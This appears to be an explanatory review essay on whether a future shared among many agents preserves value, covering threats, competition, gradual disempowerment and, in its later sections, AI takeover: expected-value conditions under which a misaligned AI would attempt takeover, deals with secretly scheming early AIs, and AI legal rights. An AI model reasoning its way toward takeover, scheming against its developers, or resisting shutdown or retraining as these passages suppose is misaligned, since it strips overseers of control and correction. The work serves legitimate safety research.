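Forethought gives several reasons why b might be large. Some moral views give bads much more weight than goods, and some bads may take fewer resources to produce than the goods that would make up for them. A threatener also has a reason to look for whatever her victim hates most per unit of resources. If she searches thoroughly, the result is extreme optimisation for something bad.

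If A's values are satiable, she can lose 40% of the galaxies and still do well, but threats that are carried out may ruin the future for her. If she counts goods and bads separately, with an equal limit on each, Forethought expects a large civilisation to reach both limits, so the total is zero at best. If she limits only the goods, the total will probably be negative. If she instead subtracts the bads from the goods before applying a limit, and doesn't weight the bads too heavily, Forethought expects a mostly great future even if some threats are carried out.

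Threats can do damage even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to those who are more willing. In the no-share version of the claim, A has nothing for anyone to extort, but threats against the agents who do have power may still harm her, especially if their values are close to hers. The best way to threaten an agent who shares her horror of suffering is to threaten to cause suffering, while a threat against a paperclip maximiser might only involve melting paperclips.

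Nobody knows how common such threats would be. Forethought says there is very little public writing about them, partly because researchers worry that spreading the ideas could make threats more likely. It also says it hasn't looked into the problem deeply itself.

### Selection for growth

Competition can also change which agents hold power, even if nobody steals anything or changes their mind. In an invented example, 99% of resources belong to agents who spend some of their output on things they value, and their holdings grow by 4% in each period. The other 1% belongs to agents who care mainly about growing, so they reinvest everything and their holdings grow by 5%. After 500 periods the faster growers own about 55% of all resources, and after 1,000 periods they own about 99%.

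The standard reply is that a patient agent can also reinvest everything, keep its share, and pursue its values later. This reply relies on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy any strategy their rivals use. If it is true, a utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser might behave identically for a long time and differ only in what they eventually do with their resources.

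This works only if whoever eventually spends the resources still has the original values. An agent that expands must copy itself and design successors, some of which may want something else. If 1% of its resources pass to such successors in each generation, it keeps 37% after 100 generations and less than 1% after 500. Careful checking would reduce the losses but also slow the agent down. An agent that is happy for its successors to have power, whatever their values, can skip the checks. People who expect values and competition to stay coupled base their argument on this difference. They compare such agents to countries whose colonies broke away and became very influential.

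Competition also pushes in the other direction, since an agent that never checks its successors' values will soon have few successors like itself. Competition may therefore favour values that are fairly stable but still drift enough for selection to act on them. One proponent of this argument puts the chance that competition will shape values indefinitely at more than 30%, which still leaves a large chance that patient agents will succeed.

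Carlsmith gives further reasons to doubt the strategy-stealing assumption in his talk on whether good values can compete. A rival may be willing to lie and steal when a good agent isn't. The most competitive strategy may involve tyranny or suffering, which a good agent intrinsically wants to avoid. Good agents may also have frail humans to protect, or may spend time reflecting while others act.

His most worrying case is the locust-like agent, which values growth for its own sake. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to travel 1% faster to the next. A paperclip maximiser would agree to ban this because it wants the galaxies for paperclips, but a locust-like agent would refuse because it wants to burn them. Losing to locusts is not a coordination loss, because the locusts get what they want at everyone else's expense and no agreement would suit both sides.

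The danger depends partly on whether physics makes a settled galaxy easy to defend. If it does, locusts can take only what nobody else has reached. One reader of the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space, so the expected loss from leaving locusts unchecked would be about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident people are about this.

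He also doubts that a world of locusts would be completely worthless. They would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, and perhaps any mind able to do this is conscious. The proponent of continued coupling guesses that the winners of a long competition would be like an unknown alien species, whose future would be about 10% as good as one under human control. There is some reason to expect such a future to be better than paperclips, because long competition would tend to weed out agents fixed on a single arbitrary goal. If so, few of the original agents would have their values fulfilled at all, and the future would not fit Carlsmith's definition of multipolar value fragility, which assumes that the agents optimise for their own values on reflection.

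### Competition between people and AI systems

Human values might lose influence even if no AI system seizes power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need people to take part. As AI systems replace human labour and thought, voters and consumers may lose much of their influence, and institutions will have less reason to keep people satisfied. Competitors may displace anyone who resists. A government that wanted to slow the process would also have to worry about rival states.

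Economic power shapes political decisions and culture, so people who lose influence over the economy may find it harder to correct it through politics. Kulveit and colleagues think that a loss of influence in one area could similarly make it harder to correct losses in the others. Some of this would be a coordination loss. For example, the owners of competing companies might all prefer to keep people in charge but replace them because each expects the others to.

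*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that before people compete with autonomous AI systems, they will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from human values while people still do part of it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. This is a good reason not to treat disempowerment as inevitable, since a long pause would give institutions time to adapt. But a pause wouldn't remove the incentive to replace people wherever AI systems already do the work better or more cheaply.

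### Cooperation that grows out of competition

Competition also produced many of the values that people now want to protect. Millidge argues in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (December 2025) that friendship, anger at cheats and ideals such as justice all help groups to cooperate, and that groups who cooperate beat individuals who don't. He also points out that many species of plankton coexist in the oceans despite fierce competition, because when one species becomes very common, others gain by evolving to counter it.

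Millidge thinks such values evolve only among agents that have roughly equal power, gain something from working together, and remember how others have behaved. The agents must also be unable to calculate every consequence, so that they rely on general rules such as not stealing. AI systems might have excellent memories and be able to inspect one another's thoughts, which would help them cooperate. But if they could work out exactly when cheating would benefit them, they might have no use for general rules. If they could prevent cheating altogether, they might not need many of the values that people developed to control it.

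A commenter on the talk replied that machines might trust and help one another without extending this to humans, and perhaps without having any experiences of their own. The commenter thought that a world containing only companies would be dead, even though companies have reputations and keep agreements. The main difficulty with relying on competition to protect A seems to be that the agents may cooperate, and so avoid waste and war, but still build something A finds worthless.

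### Agents who destroy value

A plural future may also be at risk from a single member who wants to ruin it. Forethought calls such agents destroyers, and its self-described wild guess is that they make up between one in 10^4 and one in 10^8 of all powerholders. A destroyer might start an extremely wasteful race through space or set off false vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached.

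The table shows the probability that at least one powerholder is a destroyer, assuming each has the same independent chance of being one.

| Rate of destroyers | Chance of at least one among 10,000 powerholders | Chance among a million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10^4 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 10^6 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 in 10^8 | 0.01% | 1% |

Satiable values don't help here, because A would lose her share along with everyone else. However, Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one agent could do so much damage. The others would probably foresee the danger, and could demand verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. An agent that doesn't want to destroy anything might still threaten to do so to extort concessions.

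### What could limit the losses

When all the agents would rather avoid a race, they all have a reason to support an agreement. Carlsmith is therefore optimistic that advanced agents could avoid many losses from such races by making commitments they can't break.

Binding commitments are less clearly useful against threats, since a device that forces an agent to keep a promise could also force it to carry out a threat. The agents could ban threats, and a balance of power would help if those who feared becoming the next victim joined forces to punish extortion. But an agent that is hard to threaten might do better without a legal system that reliably prevented threats, and Forethought isn't sure that everyone would accept such a system or that it would last.

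Locusts would be even harder to deal with, because the others would have to stop anyone from creating them or keep them from growing. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably need a lot of this kind of control, but he finds that frightening. An authority strong enough to enforce it could also impose tyranny or end growth and learning.

Coordination losses give A some reason to prefer a single ruler. As explained in the section on divided resources, an A with linear values is indifferent between a peaceful division and a lottery for sole rule. If rivalry destroys 40% of the resources, she should prefer the lottery, unless deals among the owners make the rest at least two-thirds more valuable to her.

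But a single ruler brings other dangers. Forethought warns that a dictator might be surrounded by people who depend on him completely and dare not question his values. Millidge adds that nothing checks a sole ruler's power, so everything depends on what that ruler wants. Sole rule also may not end competition. Messages between distant stars take years, so a ruler would have to let agents run its colonies largely on their own. These agents' values might drift from the ruler's, and some agents might begin to multiply for their own benefit, which Millidge compares to cancer.

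## What the claim means for AI takeover

In an AI takeover, AI systems take control of the world from humans. Carlsmith looks for value fragility in three parts of the argument for worrying about takeover: what an AI would do after taking over, why it would try to take over if success were easy, and why it would try if success were hard.

### After a takeover

Fragility bears most directly on what an AI would do once it was in charge. A superintelligent system could have almost any goal, but Carlsmith points out that this doesn't show developers would fail to give it a good one, just as a gun can fire in any direction and people still hit what they aim at. Fragility fills this gap because it implies that nearly all the goals close to the right one are also bad. People who reject fragility can still worry about AI takeover if they think developers aim so poorly that they would miss even a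 large target.

If the multipolar claim is true, a takeover by a thousand different AI systems would leave humans with as poor a future as a takeover by one. If it is false, the number of systems may matter a great deal, since a thousand systems might compromise on something that humans also value.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's *The Polarity Problem* argues that a large number of AI systems would be safer. In its example, each new system has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humans have a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population of systems survives, about a tenth of them will be on humanity's side, and humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do.

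This argument concerns the some-share version, because a tenth of the systems have the right values. Such a share is better than an equal chance of sole rule for someone with satiable values, but no better for someone with linear ones (see the section on divided resources). The argument doesn't help if every system's values are slightly wrong. It also assumes that the systems' values vary independently, which those of copies of one model wouldn't. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that a long war between AI systems could make humans "civilian casualties", and that if such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single system might be safer.

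They also model whether several systems would survive at all. The first powerful AI plans an attack on its rivals, and the second, which starts later, plans a defence. The first ends up alone if

attack time < lag + defence time.

If the second AI system starts 60 days after the first, an attack takes 6 days and a defence takes 3, the first system wins easily. If the lag is 15 days, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3, the second system finishes its defence 12 days before the attack is complete. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect attacks to take less time than defences, and less time than the lag. Either condition would be enough to produce a single winner, so a takeover that leaves many systems in power may be less likely than one that leaves a single system in power.

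### When takeover would be easy

An AI deciding whether to take over has to compare the world it would then control with the best it could get peacefully. It also has to consider the chance of failure, how bad failure would be, and whether it objects to anything it would have to do to take over. Carlsmith notes that most of these considerations stop mattering if the AI is so capable that it could succeed in many ways, because it can then ignore the risk of failure and choose a method it doesn't object to.

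Even a small gain is then enough to motivate a takeover. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that would get 99% of its possible value from a world run by humans. Human values are hardly fragile by its standards, but it may still take over to get the last 1%.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI with excellent values, unless it cares about fairness or legitimacy in a way that rules out taking power. Yudkowsky's idea of an AI that does what idealised humans would want avoids the problem of fragile values, but such an AI would still run the future without letting anyone stop it. When takeover is easy, fragility therefore matters more to whether humans would like the result than to whether a takeover happens.

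### When takeover would be hard

An AI considering a takeover that might fail has to weigh how much better, by its own values, its world would be than the one humans would build. In this case the AI is agent A, and humans are the agents who shape the future. A paperclip maximiser sees little value in human flourishing, just as humans see little value in a universe of paperclips. An AI whose values differ only slightly from ours needs some other reason to expect so little value from a future we shape.

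Single-agent fragility gives an AI a reason to dislike a future optimised for any one person's values. But a human-run world would probably contain many value systems, so the AI needs the multipolar claim to conclude that this world would be nearly worthless. Suppose that, as in the earlier merger example, a hundred equally powerful human factions all value X but each slightly prefers its own W. The AI also values X. It would score any one faction's ideal future at 0.1%. If the factions merged, they would make X, and the AI would score the future at 100% even though it had no power.

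An illustrative calculation shows how much this could matter. Let h be the AI's score for the human-run world, p its chance of a successful takeover, and f its score if it tries and fails. Success gives it 100%. If it simply maximises its expected score, it tries when

p + (1 − p)f > h.

Suppose a takeover attempt has a 30% chance of success (p), and a failed attempt is worth −5% to the AI (f) because humans respond by deleting it and working against its aims. An attempt is then worth 0.3 × 100% − 0.7 × 5% = 26.5%.

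| AI's score for the human-run world | Expected score from an attempt | Chance of success needed to justify one | Better option for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26.5% | About 6% | Attempt |
| 60% | 26.5% | About 62% | Cooperate |

An AI that scores the human-run future at 60% and a successful takeover at 100% is deterred only if failing would leave it with a low enough score. With a 30% chance of success, it cooperates if a failed attempt would leave it with a future it scores below about 43%. If failure would leave it with 55%, trying is worth 68.5%, so it tries. Even an AI that likes the human-run world is deterred only if it believes that a failed takeover would put that world, or its own place in it, at risk.

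An AI that needs help to take over would have to share what it gains. Suppose it acts with nine equal partners, each of which would fill its share with things the AI finds worthless. Success is now worth only 10% to the AI, so at the same odds an attempt is worth −0.5%. It would do better to accept the human-run world, even if that world is worth only 1% to it. Joining the attempt would be better only if the chance of success were above 40%, though having nine partners might well raise the chance that far.

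If the AI scored its partners' portions at 60%, success would be worth 64% and an attempt 15.7%. So takeover is more attractive to AI systems that give a low score to a future shaped by human values, but a joint takeover is less attractive if they also give low scores to futures shaped by one another's values. The most worrying case is a group of systems that like one another's values and dislike ours.

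Carlsmith gives other reasons an AI might be content with a human-run world. Humans might not optimise very hard. The AI might mainly want to follow instructions, finish its task or receive a reward soon, and humans might not produce anything it found strange until long after the period it cared about. He also finds it odd to imagine AI systems reasoning about anything as philosophical as value fragility, although he expects sufficiently intelligent ones to recognise it if it is true.

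### Offering AI systems a share

Humans could raise h by credibly promising the AI part of the future. If the AI values the human-run world at 1% of its ideal and has linear values, a share of about 26% would make cooperation worth as much to it as a takeover attempt. Suppose human values are also linear, the AI's ideal future is worthless to us, and a failed attempt does no damage. Humans can then expect 70% of the value of their ideal future if they refuse to share and 74% if they make the deal, so both sides can gain slightly from sharing.

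The deal falls through if the AI doubts the promise. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that humans will keep their word, it will want a share of about 52%. That would leave humans with 48%, and they would do better to refuse and risk a takeover attempt. But if the AI is satiable and a thousandth of all resources would give it a score of 99%, even a 50% chance of receiving that thousandth gives it an expected score of about 50%, and it would accept.

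*Making deals with early schemers* (2025), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a system with a good chance of taking over might demand a large part of the future, and would want still more to compensate for the risk of betrayal. The paper therefore focuses on "early schemers", systems that secretly work against humans but are too weak to have much hope of taking over. These systems might accept payment for revealing their misalignment or helping to stop more dangerous systems built later. A commenter on the paper argued that such offers would be extremely cheap if the systems had satiable values, and that failing to make them would waste a great opportunity.

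Value fragility may make early AI systems more willing to make deals with humans. According to *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, neither humans nor an early AI can be confident that later systems will share their values, so both want to prevent a later takeover. If the early AI thinks a successor with slightly different values would build a nearly worthless future, it has little to gain by waiting for that successor instead of making a deal. The reader who thought these offers would require humans to give up little suggested varying the training data between generations to make successive systems less alike.

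### Legal rights for AI systems

Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a more general form of power-sharing in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They begin with a game between humans and AI systems under present law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. Each side can either attack, by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals.

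| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000. This happens even though peace is worth 60% as much to the AI as a successful surprise attack. So even if a shared world scores highly, the two sides may still fight if each expects the other to attack.

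Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down or change its goals. A right not to be deleted could help with some payoffs. Salib and Goldstein suppose that the law makes humans leave 1,500 to an AI that obeys them, while they keep 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. But if a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer works, because leaving the AI the 1,000 it could get by fighting would leave humans with 2,999, less than they would get by ignoring it. An AI might also doubt that humans would keep honouring a right that reduced their payoff so much.

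Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Humans might give an AI computing power for its own goals in return for a cure for a cancer. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, though not a contract never to attack each other, since nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein expect the long-run gains from billions of small bargains to exceed what either side could win by fighting. Once an AI had property and future income to lose, fines and other penalties could deter it too.

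If trade doubled the value of peace to 6,000 each and changed nothing else, neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expected an attack would still do better to attack, since it would get 1,000 instead of 0. Trade makes peace stable in this example, but to start it, each side still has to trust the other not to attack.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to moderately powerful systems, which could do humans great harm but would risk a lot in a war. A system that could take over easily might need nothing from humans. Salib and Goldstein think trade could continue for longer than many people expect, because even an AI that was better than humans at everything might pay them to do less valuable work while it did something more profitable. Such trade seems less likely if the AI can cheaply make more copies of itself, or if it would rather have the resources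 that humans use.

### Trust, enforcement and cost

An AI has unusual reasons to distrust an offer. Its developers can train it to hold false beliefs, and can fake the messages and documents it sees. An offer might be a test, and an AI that revealed its real goals by accepting could be retrained instead of getting what it was offered. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues for limits on lying to AI systems so that humans can make them credible promises.

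Even a genuine offer can be hard to enforce. *A taxonomy of barriers* gives the example of money transferred to a bank account in an AI's name. Without legal rights, the AI couldn't easily stop someone from taking the money back. Humans could create a trust to hold assets for the AI, but the trustees might betray the AI. An AI might also reasonably wonder whether anyone would defend its property, since people may not see theft from an AI as a threat to their own property.

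Having many centres of power might make a human-run world better by the AI's standards, but it also makes it harder for anyone to guarantee the AI a place in that world. An AI company can't promise part of the future on behalf of humanity, and later governments might refuse to honour what it had offered. One reader of *A taxonomy of barriers* thought governments would strongly object to private companies negotiating with systems they knew to be misaligned.

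Humans also have reasons to distrust AIs. They can check evidence that an AI sabotaged its work, but may find out too late whether it has kept a promise not to take over. *A taxonomy of barriers* therefore favours deals that both sides can complete quickly, with payments that humans can't take back. Such deals are better suited to buying information or useful work than lasting peace.

Paying an AI can also be dangerous, because money and computing power that it can use freely are valuable for almost any goal, including a later takeover. An early AI might have worse values than its successors, and humans could then lose by helping it stop those successors from taking over. If AI capabilities advance very quickly, there may be little time between when developers can control a system without a deal and when it is too powerful to want anything they can offer.
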